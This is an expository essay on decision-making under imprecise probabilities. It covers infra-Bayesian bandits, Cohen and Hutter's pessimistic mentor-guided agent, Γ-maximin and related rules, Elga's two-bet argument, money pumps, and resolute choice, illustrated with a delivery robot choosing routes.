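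To be consistent in this way, an agent must give up what Siniscalchi called consequentialism. On a green morning, the robot's choice depends on what it would have done and earned on an amber one. If it had been committed to the safe route on amber, both offsets would be 20, and the safe route would also be the better choice on green. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this kind of dependence when they described an agent whose past spending affected its later bets. The designer must also fix the utilities before learning starts, because the offsets are amounts of utility, whereas a Bayesian agent can update its beliefs first and settle its utilities later.

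### Imprecise bandits

An agent with a consistent update rule may still learn slowly. Kosoy studied learning speed in a simple setting called a *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines. In each round the agent picks an option, called an arm, and sees an outcome. Only what the agent has learned carries over to the next round.

In the final version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), Kosoy gives every arm a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and may take everything that has happened so far into account. The agent's *regret* over N rounds is

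N × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (agent's expected total reward),

calculated for the behavior of nature that is worst for the agent. The first term is what the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known all the credal sets. It is also the value of a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, between the agent and nature.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighborhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed average, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. At a light that is red for *x* seconds and green for *y* seconds, a driver waits *x*²/(2(*x* + *y*)) seconds on average, because the chance of hitting red is *x*/(*x* + *y*) and the average wait at red is *x*/2. In the worst case, all the residents choose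 the road with the longer wait, so the city judges a setting by that road. It must still learn how many trips people make in total.

This standard is less demanding than the usual one in research on adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. If everyone always goes to the beach, a city with zero regret in Kosoy's sense may still have longer waits than a city that planned for beachgoers. Appel and Kosoy defend the weaker standard by citing Tian and colleagues' result that, in some robust Markov decision processes, any learner's regret against the best actions in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

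Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until it has enough outcomes to shrink the list substantially. It then removes the hypotheses that fit badly and repeats. The agent is pessimistic about outcomes within a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. This optimism makes it explore, and if rewards fall short of the guarantee, the data count against the hypothesis.

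Kosoy proves that the expected regret is at most of the order of

(R/S) × D₁² × D₂^(5/6) × √N + D₁² × C,

leaving out logarithmic factors. D₁ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, D₂ is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome, and C is the range of the rewards. R depends on the size of the numbers that describe a hypothesis. S, which is at most 1, is the sine of an angle that measures how sharply the averages allowed by a hypothesis meet the boundary of what is possible, and a small value makes learning slow. Because the main term grows with √N, average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, which may be infinite.

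The theorem has four conditions:

- A credal set restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, so a hypothesis can fix an average but can't merely put a limit on it.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change faster than the outcome does.
- The hypotheses correspond to points in a space with finitely many dimensions, and the equations depend linearly on those points.

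The shortcut example seems to fail the second condition, since "between 0.6 and 0.9" is a pair of limits, but the range can follow from equations if the robot sees more than its reward. Kosoy notes that hypotheses defined by such limits often have poor regret bounds when the agent sees only its reward. Suppose the shortcut is clear on 90 percent of dry days and 60 percent of wet ones, and the robot makes no assumption about how often it rains. The overall probability can then be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. If the robot learns each evening what the weather was and whether the shortcut was clear, it can estimate the two fixed rates while still assuming nothing about the rain. For conditional probabilities like these, S has its best value, 1.

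The bound describes how regret grows but guarantees little about performance over a realistic period. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month. Three symptoms may appear, one of them unpredictable, with S = 1, R ≤ 12, D₁ = 10 and D₂ = 5. The main term is then about 4,600 × √N. If the rewards span two units, the bound on average regret stays above that entire span for about five million months, even ignoring the hidden factors. The algorithm may do far better than the theorem guarantees.

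Appel and Kosoy later reduced the dependence on the number of dimensions from D₁² to D₁. They also proved a bound for reinforcement learning in episodes, where each action affects what happens next. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, regret is at most of the order of H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound is lower when T is above roughly S⁷A/H⁶. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 40 episodes. For 100 states, with the same actions and steps, it is 400 million.

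Neither of these new algorithms is known to run efficiently on large problems. Kosoy's post *linear infra bayesian bandits* suggests that the linear case is unsolved mainly because nobody has got around to it, and describes the work as a test that infra-Bayesian learning doesn't require impractical amounts of data. Researchers tested small infra-Bayesian agents in 2026, but on far simpler problems.

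### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An earlier design deals with mistakes an agent can't undo. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealized agent that has an ordinary Bayesian prior over models but doesn't average over them. It selects models in descending order of current probability until their total probability passes a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst case over the selected models.

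Suppose the robot has four models of how often the shortcut is clear: 80 percent of the time (probability 0.5), 75 percent (0.3), 60 percent (0.15) and 30 percent (0.05). With β = 0.7, it considers the first two models, the shortcut is worth at least 50, and the robot takes it. With β = 0.9, it also considers the third, the shortcut's worst-case value falls to 20, and the robot takes the safe route. A designer can therefore set how cautious the robot is by choosing β.

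A pessimistic agent of this kind avoids experiments, so it might never learn that a model is too pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which could be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step the agent estimates what the mentor would achieve, using models drawn at random according to their current probabilities. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a small random margin, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

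Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent does at least about as well as its mentor in the long run, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, the agent will not cause an event that has never happened before. For every model that fits the data, the agent can consider a second model that makes the same predictions until the event first occurs and predicts no reward from then on. No observation made before the event can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model on its list and avoids the event, even if its designers never thought of that event.

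These proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, the assumption infra-Bayesianism was built to avoid. The agent also needs far more computing power than any real machine has. It avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, unless the mentor tries them first.

Later work applied pessimism to models of the mentor instead of models of the environment. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that considers several likely models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. As a result, events that would be unlikely with the mentor acting throughout remain unlikely when the imitator acts. Developers often train a language model for reward while penalizing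 it for departing from a second model that predicts human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that this penalty can fail with a very capable agent, because a Bayesian predictor gives some probability to strange actions in new situations. It proposes the pessimistic imitator as a replacement, though only in theory.

### When every action might be disastrous

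A common objection to all these agents is that they would do nothing useful in a world where anything might go wrong. This is true of a robot that applies Γ-maximin to a single credal set if the set includes a distribution under which an earthquake is certain. In an earthquake, either route is worth −3,000, and staying in the depot is worth −2,990. On a normal day, staying in the depot is worth 0. The robot compares only the worst cases, −3,000 and −2,990, so it stays in the depot every day.

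An infra-Bayesian agent can put the earthquake in a separate hypothesis. Say it gives a weight of 0.95 to "the shortcut is clear with probability 0.75 to 0.9" and 0.05 to "there may be an earthquake". The options are then worth

- shortcut: 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −102.5
- safe route: 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −112
- depot: 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 2,990 = −149.5

and the robot takes the shortcut. The earthquake lowers every value by almost the same amount, so it hardly affects the comparison. A disaster that the agent can do nothing about drops out completely.

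This reply works less well if the disaster depends on the action. If the earthquake is replaced with a bridge collapse that can happen only on the shortcut, and the weights stay the same, the shortcut is still worth −102.5, but the safe route is worth 40. The robot will take the shortcut only if the weight on the collapse hypothesis is below about 0.3 percent. Its choice now depends on the kind of exact number that is supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism limits the scope of worst-case reasoning, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each possible disaster.

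Cohen and Hutter's agent has another option, which is to hand control to the mentor. It is likely to do so when every action might be disastrous, because its own worst-case value is then low. This helps if the mentor knows the bridge is safe, but it can be tedious for a human mentor, who must answer the same question many times before the agent stops asking.

The bandit and episodic theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always start again. Kosoy's learner tries the arm that looks best under its most optimistic hypothesis and drops the hypothesis if the results are poor. This works for traffic lights, where a bad setting causes one day of delays, but a robot using this method would have to cross the bridge to learn whether it was safe.

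## Does caution come from the representation or from the decision rule?

Kosoy's learner and Cohen and Hutter's agent both consider several models of the world at once, but Kosoy's learner tries unfamiliar options to find out how good they are, while Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids them. This suggests that caution depends less on how an agent describes its uncertainty than on how it chooses actions. Comparing how the other methods describe uncertainty would help test this.

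### How the formalisms fit together

Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, compare formalisms by the credal sets they can express. One formalism generalizes another if it can express every credal set that the other can. Credal sets are the most general, belief functions can express some of them, and possibility distributions can express fewer still.

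An agent can turn a possibility distribution into a belief function by sorting the outcomes by possibility and using the gaps between successive values as masses. Suppose the robot gives "clear" a possibility of 1, "delayed" 0.7 and "blocked" 0.4. It puts a mass of 0.3 on "clear", 0.3 on "clear or delayed", and the remaining 0.4 on all three outcomes together. The plausibility of each outcome then equals its possibility.

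Not every credal set corresponds to a belief function. Suppose a parcel is in one of three depots, and the robot knows only that no depot has more than an even chance of holding it. The lower probability is then 0.5 for each pair of depots and 0 for each single depot. A belief function with these values would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but the masses must sum to 1.

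The narrower formalisms are simpler to use. With ten outcomes, an agent needs 1,022 numbers to list the lower probability of every group of outcomes, but only 9 for a possibility distribution. Two possibility distributions can also express a range that a single distribution cannot. Grades of 1 for "clear" and 0.4 for "blocked" make the probability of "clear" at least 0.6, while grades of 0.9 for "clear" and 1 for "blocked" make it at most 0.9. A robot that keeps both distributions has the range 0.6 to 0.9.

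Info-gap's ranges form a growing family of credal sets. The robot starts with 0.8 alone, widens the range to 0.75–0.85, and can continue until it runs from 0 to 1. If the unknown is a quantity such as a price, each range represents all probability distributions over the prices in it. Destercke and colleagues note that nested intervals, each with a degree of confidence, are equivalent to a possibility distribution. Info-gap uses the intervals without the degrees of confidence. Qualitative possibility theory doesn't fit into this scheme, because an ordering of outcomes alone doesn't determine a credal set.

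Destercke and colleagues add that the scheme holds only from a "static point of view", and Denœux points out that belief functions and imprecise probabilities have different rules for updating. In Ellsberg's one-urn example, an agent assigns a mass of one third to "red" and two thirds to "black or yellow", then learns that the ball isn't yellow. Under Dempster's rule, the two thirds moves to "black", so the probability of black is 2/3. Under the standard method for credal sets, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as updating every distribution separately, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. An agent that maximizes its lower expectation will bet on black after using Dempster's rule and on red after using the standard method. Two agents with the same initial credal set and decision rule can therefore choose differently after receiving the same evidence.

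### The shortcut under each rule

This table brings together the robot's choices from earlier sections.

| Description of the uncertainty | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One probability, 0.8 | Expected utility | Shortcut |
| One probability, 0.8 | Expected utility with a curved utility function | Safe route |
| Credal set, 0.6 to 0.9 | Γ-maximin | Safe route |
| Credal set, 0.6 to 0.9 | Γ-maximax | Shortcut |
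| Credal set, 0.6 to 0.9 | Hurwicz | Shortcut if the weight on the worst case is below 2/3 |
| Credal set, 0.6 to 0.9 | Minimax regret over average payoffs | Shortcut |
| Credal set, 0.6 to 0.9 | Interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility | Either route |
| Belief function, masses 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 | Highest lower expectation | Safe route |
| Belief function, masses 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 | Pignistic probabilities over two outcomes | Shortcut |
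| Possibility, 1 for "clear" and 0.4 for "blocked" | Pessimistic | Safe route |
| Possibility, 1 for "clear" and 0.4 for "blocked" | Optimistic | Shortcut |
| Info-gap, estimate 0.8 | Most robust option, requirement 30 | Safe route |
| Info-gap, estimate 0.8 | Most robust option, requirement 50 | Shortcut |

With every description, the robot takes the safe route in one row and the shortcut in another. For info-gap, the two rows use the same rule and differ only in the requirement.

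In Denœux's example of four stocks, the investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. Stock A has the highest worst payoff (23), B has the smallest maximum regret (26), C has the highest best payoff (96), and D has the highest average payoff (41). Each stock is therefore the best choice under a different decision rule, although the investor's knowledge is the same throughout.

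Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for choosing under complete ignorance, and some of these rules violate them. Under one axiom, splitting a scenario in two should make no difference if the payoffs stay the same. In Denœux's example, the investor splits scenario 1 according to whether there is life on Mars. Scenario 1 now counts twice in the average, so B overtakes D by 42.5 to 36.25. Minimax regret violates another axiom because its ranking depends on options the agent doesn't choose. Arrow and Hurwicz proved that, under some regularity conditions, a rule that satisfies all four axioms can depend only on the best and worst result of each option. The axioms don't determine how much weight to give each result, so they don't determine how cautious the agent should be.

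### Explorers and conservative agents

Reinforcement learning researchers use both ends of the range of values that fit the data. For *online* learning, in which an agent gathers data by acting, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that picks the option with the highest *upper confidence bound*, the top of the range. For *offline* learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of records, it presents one that picks the option with the highest *lower confidence bound*, the bottom of the range.

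Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write both as a single formula. An agent that has tried an option *n* times gives it the score

average reward + α/√*n*.

A positive α makes the agent optimistic, a negative α makes it pessimistic, and zero makes it go by the average alone. Suppose the robot has averaged 50 over 100 trips on a canal road and 55 over 4 trips on a hill road. With α = 40, the canal road scores 54 and the hill road 75, so the robot takes the hill road. With α = −40, the scores are 46 and 35, so it takes the canal road.

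An optimistic robot will correct its mistakes if it can keep learning. If the hill road is really worth 30, more trips will lower its average and shrink its bonus until the robot returns to the canal road. The pessimistic robot stays on the canal road, so if the hill road were worth 70, it would never find out. But if the optimistic robot must settle on one road using only its existing records, it has no chance to correct a mistake.

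Pessimism isn't the best policy for every fixed dataset. Xiao and colleagues define regret as the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of the chosen one. They prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic agents all have nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret, as long as α keeps each option's score within its confidence interval. They also prove that any algorithm that is optimal in one environment will do arbitrarily worse than the best possible in another.

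The case for pessimism depends on which options the records cover. A pessimistic agent does well if they contain plenty of data on at least one good option. An optimistic agent needs plenty of data on every option that is worse than some good one, so that none looks attractive merely because it is unfamiliar. If there are ten options and the records thoroughly cover a random five, the theoretical limit on regret is lower for the pessimistic agent with a probability of at least 251/252. With two options and thorough records of one, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least one half. These figures compare theoretical limits, but in simulations by Xiao and colleagues, each kind of agent also did best in some cases.

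Developers can make the same switch when they train language models on human preferences. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the usual estimate of what people prefer, and the sign of that term determines whether the training is optimistic or pessimistic. An agent can also combine optimism and pessimism, as Kosoy's bandit learner does.

### The least favorable prior

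A Γ-maximin robot that takes the safe route behaves just like a precise Bayesian who puts the probability of "clear" at 0.65. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give conditions under which a Bayesian match like this always exists. There must be finitely many outcomes, utilities must be bounded, the credal set K must be closed and convex, and the agent must be free to randomize. If there are also finitely many basic options, then

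max over *a* of min over *p* in K of Eₚ(*a*) = min over *p* in K of max over *a* of Eₚ(*a*),

where *a* can be a random choice among the options. The left side is the most the agent can guarantee itself. The right side is the expected value of the best option under the *least favorable prior*, the distribution that makes this value as low as possible.

Let V be the value of both sides. The Γ-maximin choice is worth at least V under every distribution in K, including the least favorable prior. But no option is worth more than V under that prior, so the Γ-maximin choice is one of the best options under that prior.

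In the shortcut example V is 40, and any probability of "clear" from 0.6 to 0.7 is least favorable. With the ferry added, the robot can guarantee 44.4 by taking the shortcut with probability 4/9 and the ferry with probability 5/9. The least favorable probability is now 0.722, where the shortcut and the ferry are each worth 44.4. A Bayesian with that prior would be indifferent between this mixture and either route alone, but the worst case is only 20 for the shortcut alone and 16 for the ferry alone. Grünwald and Dawid warn that several options can be best against the least favorable prior without all of them being Γ-maximin choices, so a designer who finds this prior may still have to search for the cautious option.

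The least favorable prior also changes with the decision. If the robot has to forecast whether the shortcut is clear and its forecast is scored logarithmically, then by Grünwald and Dawid's theorem the least favorable prior is the distribution in the set with the most entropy, which here is the one with the probability closest to one half. The robot therefore forecasts 0.6, but in the choice involving the ferry it acts as if the probability were 0.722. A precise Bayesian would use the same probability for both decisions.

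### Choices that reveal a set of probabilities

A single choice may not distinguish a Γ-maximin agent from a pessimistic Bayesian, but further choices can. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) describes a test that uses trades. Suppose an asset is worth 100 if the shortcut is clear and −100 if it is blocked. A Bayesian that assigns a probability of 0.65 to the shortcut being clear values the asset at 30, so it buys below 30 and sells above. The Γ-maximin robot buys at 20 or less, sells at 80 or more, and refuses to trade in between. No precise Bayesian with the same utilities would refuse both to buy and to sell over a range of prices. Economists have used this behavior to explain why some people stay out of the stock market.

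A single choice can rule out every probability if the agent can't randomize. Suppose someone prefers a bet on a known urn with 49 winning balls in 100 to a bet on either color from an unknown urn. No probability fits this preference, because one of the two colors must have at least an even chance. Similarly, among the bets on a coin that Troffaes compares, Γ-maximin picks a certain 2.35. A Bayesian would always prefer one of two other bets, the first paying 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and the second paying 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing between these two at random, with probabilities 1/5 and 4/5, gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias, so at least one of them must have an expected payoff of 2.40 or more.

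These differences can disappear when an agent chooses its whole plan in advance. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that an agent using Wald's approach may have preferences that no single probability fits but still always chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a similar result for *limit orders*, which specify beforehand how much to buy or sell at each price. Suppose the asset's price is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100 and doesn't depend on whether the shortcut is clear. The robot could place an order that does nothing between 20 and 80. Changing the order to buy between 20 and 50 and sell between 50 and 80 would add a 15 percent chance of buying, at an average price of 35, and a 15 percent chance of selling, at an average of 65. The asset's value cancels out, so the change adds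 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 on average whether the shortcut is clear or blocked. A Γ-maximin robot would therefore prefer the new order, which a Bayesian could also have placed. Greinecker and Kuzmics extend the result to risk-averse agents and to prices that carry information. But a robot that waits to see the price before deciding will again refuse to trade between 20 and 80.

### What the representation adds

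A cautious rule has no effect unless the representation of uncertainty allows an act to have a range of expected utilities. As Denœux notes, the lower and upper expectations are equal when a belief function puts all its mass on single outcomes. Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule then all reduce to maximizing expected utility. How cautious the agent is under these rules depends partly on how wide its set of probability distributions is.

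Changing the formalism can change the width of the range, and with it how cautiously a robot acts. Suppose a Hurwicz robot gives the worst case a weight of 0.7. With the range 0.6 to 0.9, the shortcut scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38, so the robot takes the safe route. If its designer stores the same information as a single possibility distribution that keeps the lower limit of 0.6, the upper limit rises to 1. The shortcut then scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44, and the robot takes it, even though its decision rule and evidence haven't changed.

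The representation also determines how quickly caution fades. After three clear days in four, the three Bayesian robots with different priors put the chance of "clear" between 0.67 and 0.79. After 75 clear days in 100, they put it between 0.745 and 0.755. A Γ-maximin robot that uses all three priors takes the safe route after four days and the shortcut after 100. Its range is about 13 times narrower with 25 times as much data. A confidence interval of the kind Xiao and colleagues use would be only five times narrower, because its width is proportional to 1/√*n*. If the robot's hypothesis is that the chance can move unpredictably between 0.6 and 0.9 every day, data consistent with that hypothesis will never narrow the range.

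What the agent stores limits the rules it can use. With only an ordering of outcomes, it can't calculate an expected value. With a credal set but no best estimate, it can't apply Ellsberg's rule, which needs both. If it stores only the lowest and highest expected value of each option, it can use Γ-maximin, the Hurwicz rule or interval dominance. But maximality, E-admissibility and minimax regret compare options under the same distribution, so they need the credal set. In the ferry example, the shortcut is worth 20 to 80, the ferry 16 to 64 and the safe route 40. The agent can't tell from these ranges that the safe route is never the best of the three, because they don't show that the ferry does well exactly when the shortcut does badly.

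## Can a series of choices leave the agent worse off?

Maximality lets the robot take either the shortcut or the safe route when it has a single choice. Over several choices, an agent can end up with a combination it would have rejected at the start, even if it learns nothing and its credal set never changes.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses two bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. Both bets are about the same claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses 10 if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent decides about A and immediately afterwards about B. It knows from the start that it will be offered both, and it cares only about money.

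Suppose the agent's probability *p* for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Bets accepted | Expected value | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 15 − 25*p* | 12.5 | −5 |
| B only | 25*p* − 10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A precise Bayesian accepts A if *p* is below 0.6 and B if *p* is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. An agent that uses the whole range of probabilities may refuse both if it judges each bet on its own. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all permit it to refuse, because each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range. Γ-maximin requires it to refuse, because the lowest expected values are −5 for A and −7.5 for B. An agent that refuses both gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed it 5.

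This agent counts as exploitable because it has missed a sure gain, even though, unlike the victim of a Dutch book, it hasn't lost any money.

Elga claims only that the agent must accept at least one of the bets. He doesn't require both, since someone who is almost sure of rain does better with B alone. Elga admits that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Isaac Levi disagreed, holding that when several distributions are admissible, an agent may rely on one for its first choice and another for its second.

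The agent could avoid the problem by always using the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on the claim at exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is also too vague to support an exact price. He adds in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the midpoint rule can lead to bets no precise Bayesian would make, as the philosopher Sarah Moss showed.

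### A sure loss on the shortcut

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make but that leaves it with less than it had at the start. Suppose the robot has the safe route, worth 40. A trader offers to swap it for the shortcut, and then offers to swap the shortcut for another route that is certain to be worth 39.

The shortcut's expected value is between 20 and 80, so maximality permits both swaps. After making them, the robot has 39 instead of 40. If it tosses a fair coin whenever its rule permits two options, it makes both swaps one time in four. E-admissibility and interval dominance also permit both swaps. A Γ-maximin robot refuses the first swap because the shortcut's lower expectation is 20.

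The trader can then swap the 39 for the shortcut, the shortcut for 38, and so on. But the robot will never accept less than 20, because the shortcut is better than that under every distribution in its set. Its total loss is therefore at most 20, and it ends with no less than the worst case it accepted when it first took the shortcut.

The robot could block the pump and keep its 40 by refusing every swap unless the new option is better under all its distributions. But if the trader were going to offer 41 for the shortcut instead of 39, the same policy would make it miss a sure gain of 1. An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets also misses a sure gain.

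Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent without exact probabilities can make a reasonable series of choices. They think a decision rule may permit a sure loss but must never require one, as Bradley (2019) explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*. Maximality meets this standard because the robot is always free to refuse a swap. That may be enough for a person, who can foresee the loss and refuse. A program that breaks ties at random will sometimes take the loss, so its designer has to explicitly rule out combinations of choices that guarantee a loss.

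### Sticking to a plan

One remedy is to choose a plan for the whole series at the start. The robot compares keeping the safe route, ending with the shortcut, and ending with 39. It rejects ending with 39 under any of the rules above, because 40 is certain to be better. Likewise, an agent that considers Elga's bets together will see that accepting both is certain to be better than refusing both.

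This works only if the agent keeps to its plan. Suppose the robot plans to end with the shortcut and makes the first swap. If it then reconsiders, maximality again permits it to accept 39. Philosophers call sticking to the original plan *resolute choice*.

Elga objects to a policy of sticking to plans with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. In one situation she is offered only bet B. In another, she has just refused bet A and is then offered B. Her beliefs about rain and the consequences of accepting or refusing B are the same in both situations, yet the policy lets her refuse B only in the first. If Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga sees no more reason for a rule against it than for a rule against breaking mirrors.

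He considers letting the agent's beliefs change instead. After refusing A, the agent would discard every probability below 0.6 and would then want to accept B. A robot that had swapped 40 for the shortcut would discard every probability below 0.7 and would then refuse 39. Elga objects that this would require someone who put on a rain poncho to become confident of rain, and someone who put on a suede jacket to become confident of dry weather, although neither has learned anything about the weather.

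Elga is right that an agent that keeps to a plan doesn't choose only by its beliefs and the consequences still open to it. The same is true of an infra-Bayesian agent. But defenders of resolute choice point out that agents that keep their plans can satisfy their desires better than agents that don't. This reply is strong for software, because a designer can judge a policy by its results, and storing a plan takes very few resources.

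### Looking ahead

An agent can also predict its later choices and take them into account now. Suppose a Γ-maximin agent does this with Elga's bets. If it accepts A, it will then accept B, since holding both guarantees 5 and holding A alone has a worst case of −5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B, because B alone has a worst case of −7.5. Its first choice is therefore between a certain 5 and nothing, so it accepts A and then B.

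Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a Γ-maximin agent with this foresight never refuses both bets, whatever its range of probabilities. Let *a* be the agent's lowest probability for the claim.

- If *a* is above 0.4, bet B has a positive worst case of 25*a* − 10, so the agent accepts B even after refusing A.
- If *a* is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a worst case of 0 at most. Accepting A has a worst case of at least 5, because the agent can then accept B too. So it accepts A.

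The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credal set and expects it to stay the same. The agent must also expect to remember its first choice and to follow the same rule at the second. Elga conceded that his argument does not work against Γ-maximin with foresight, though he noted that this rule can require an agent to pay to avoid information.

The objection about Sally doesn't apply to this agent, even though it refuses B when B is offered alone and accepts it after A. Mahtani (2016) explains why in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. An agent that already holds A guarantees itself 5 by adding B, whereas B alone could lose money. The two choices have different consequences, so the agent has a reason to treat them differently.

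Foresight doesn't help an agent whose rule permits several options, because it can't predict from the rule what it will do next. Suppose an agent using E-admissibility thinks it equally likely that it will accept or refuse B. At *p* = 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 on average and refusing A is worth 5. So the agent may refuse A, and may then refuse B because refusing B is better at *p* = 0.1. Chandler shows that maximality and interval dominance also allow the agent to refuse both.

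The shortcut example works the same way. If the probability of "clear" is 0.9, the expected value for a robot that takes the shortcut and has an even chance of later accepting 39 is (80 + 39)/2 = 59.5. This is more than 40, so maximality still permits the first swap.

Mahtani argues that foresight often fails for people as well. Someone offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day may be unsure whether to pay $0.45 for it, decide on a whim, and decide differently five minutes later. She takes this instability to be typical of people without exact probabilities. If they can't predict whether they will accept B, they can't take that choice into account when deciding about A. She thinks that sticking to plans, or judging whole series of actions, could still explain why no sensible person refuses both bets.

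Her objection has little force against a program that applies Γ-maximin to a fixed credal set, since the program's later choices are easy to calculate. It matters more for an agent that breaks ties at random, or that re-estimates its credal set each time and gets slightly different limits.

### One distribution for the whole series

Three philosophers have proposed rules that prevent the agent from refusing both bets but don't rank every option by its worst case. Under Moss's rule, the agent identifies with one distribution in its set and rarely switches. Susanna Rinard's rule forbids any series of acts that is forbidden under every distribution in the set. Under Rohan Sud's rule, the agent avoids any first step that could lead to a series that isn't best under any distribution. All three rules work because no distribution in the set makes refusing both bets the best series.

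Bradley tests them on a version of Ellsberg's one-urn example, where 30 of the 90 balls are red. The agent first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. It then chooses between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow" for a second draw, with the first ball back in the urn. It makes both choices before seeing either ball.

A Γ-maximin agent makes the usual ambiguity-averse choices, red and then "black or yellow". The three rules pass Elga's test by holding the agent to one distribution, but no single distribution fits both of these choices, so the rules can't justify them as real preferences. A supporter of the rules could answer that ambiguity aversion is irrational, but Bradley notes that this gives up one of the main reasons for using imprecise probabilities.

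An agent that applies maximality to whole plans passes both tests. Betting on red and then on "black or yellow" wins one prize on average, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Another plan is better if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and a third is better if there are more, but no plan is better for every mix. Maximality therefore permits this ambiguity-averse plan but still rejects the plan of refusing both of Elga's bets. As before, the agent must keep to the plan it chooses.

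### Refusing anything worse than what it gave up

An agent can get much of the benefit of a plan by remembering the options it has passed up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies agents that leave some options unranked. It responds to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for designing AI agents that let people shut them down. Thornley's agents have no preference between some outcomes in which they shut down at different times. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that such gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to choose a series of actions worse than another it could have taken.

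Petersen distinguishes two kinds of money pump. In a *forcing* pump, the agent's preferences require every step toward the loss. In a *non-forcing* pump, they only permit the steps, as in the robot's swaps. At least when it faces no uncertainty, an agent avoids forcing pumps if its preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. It doesn't need foresight or a complete ranking of its options.

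To block non-forcing pumps, Petersen adds a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent chooses one that was not worse than any plan available to it earlier. After the robot swaps 40 for the shortcut, both the shortcut and 39 are acceptable, but the robot keeps the shortcut because 39 was worse than 40. Similarly, an agent that has refused bet A must accept bet B, because refusing both was worse than accepting both.

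Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never ends up with a result worse than another it could have reached, as long as it knows what choices lie ahead. The proof extends to uncertain events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition is unnecessary if the agent also works backward from its last choice. The proofs for uncertain events assume that the probabilities are exact and that the gaps are in the agent's ranking of outcomes. The robot learns nothing between swaps, so its routes can be treated as fixed options, and the simplest version of the result covers them.

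These results support the point in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which may be false. The argument against unranked options, for example, assumes that the agent ignores what it has given up.

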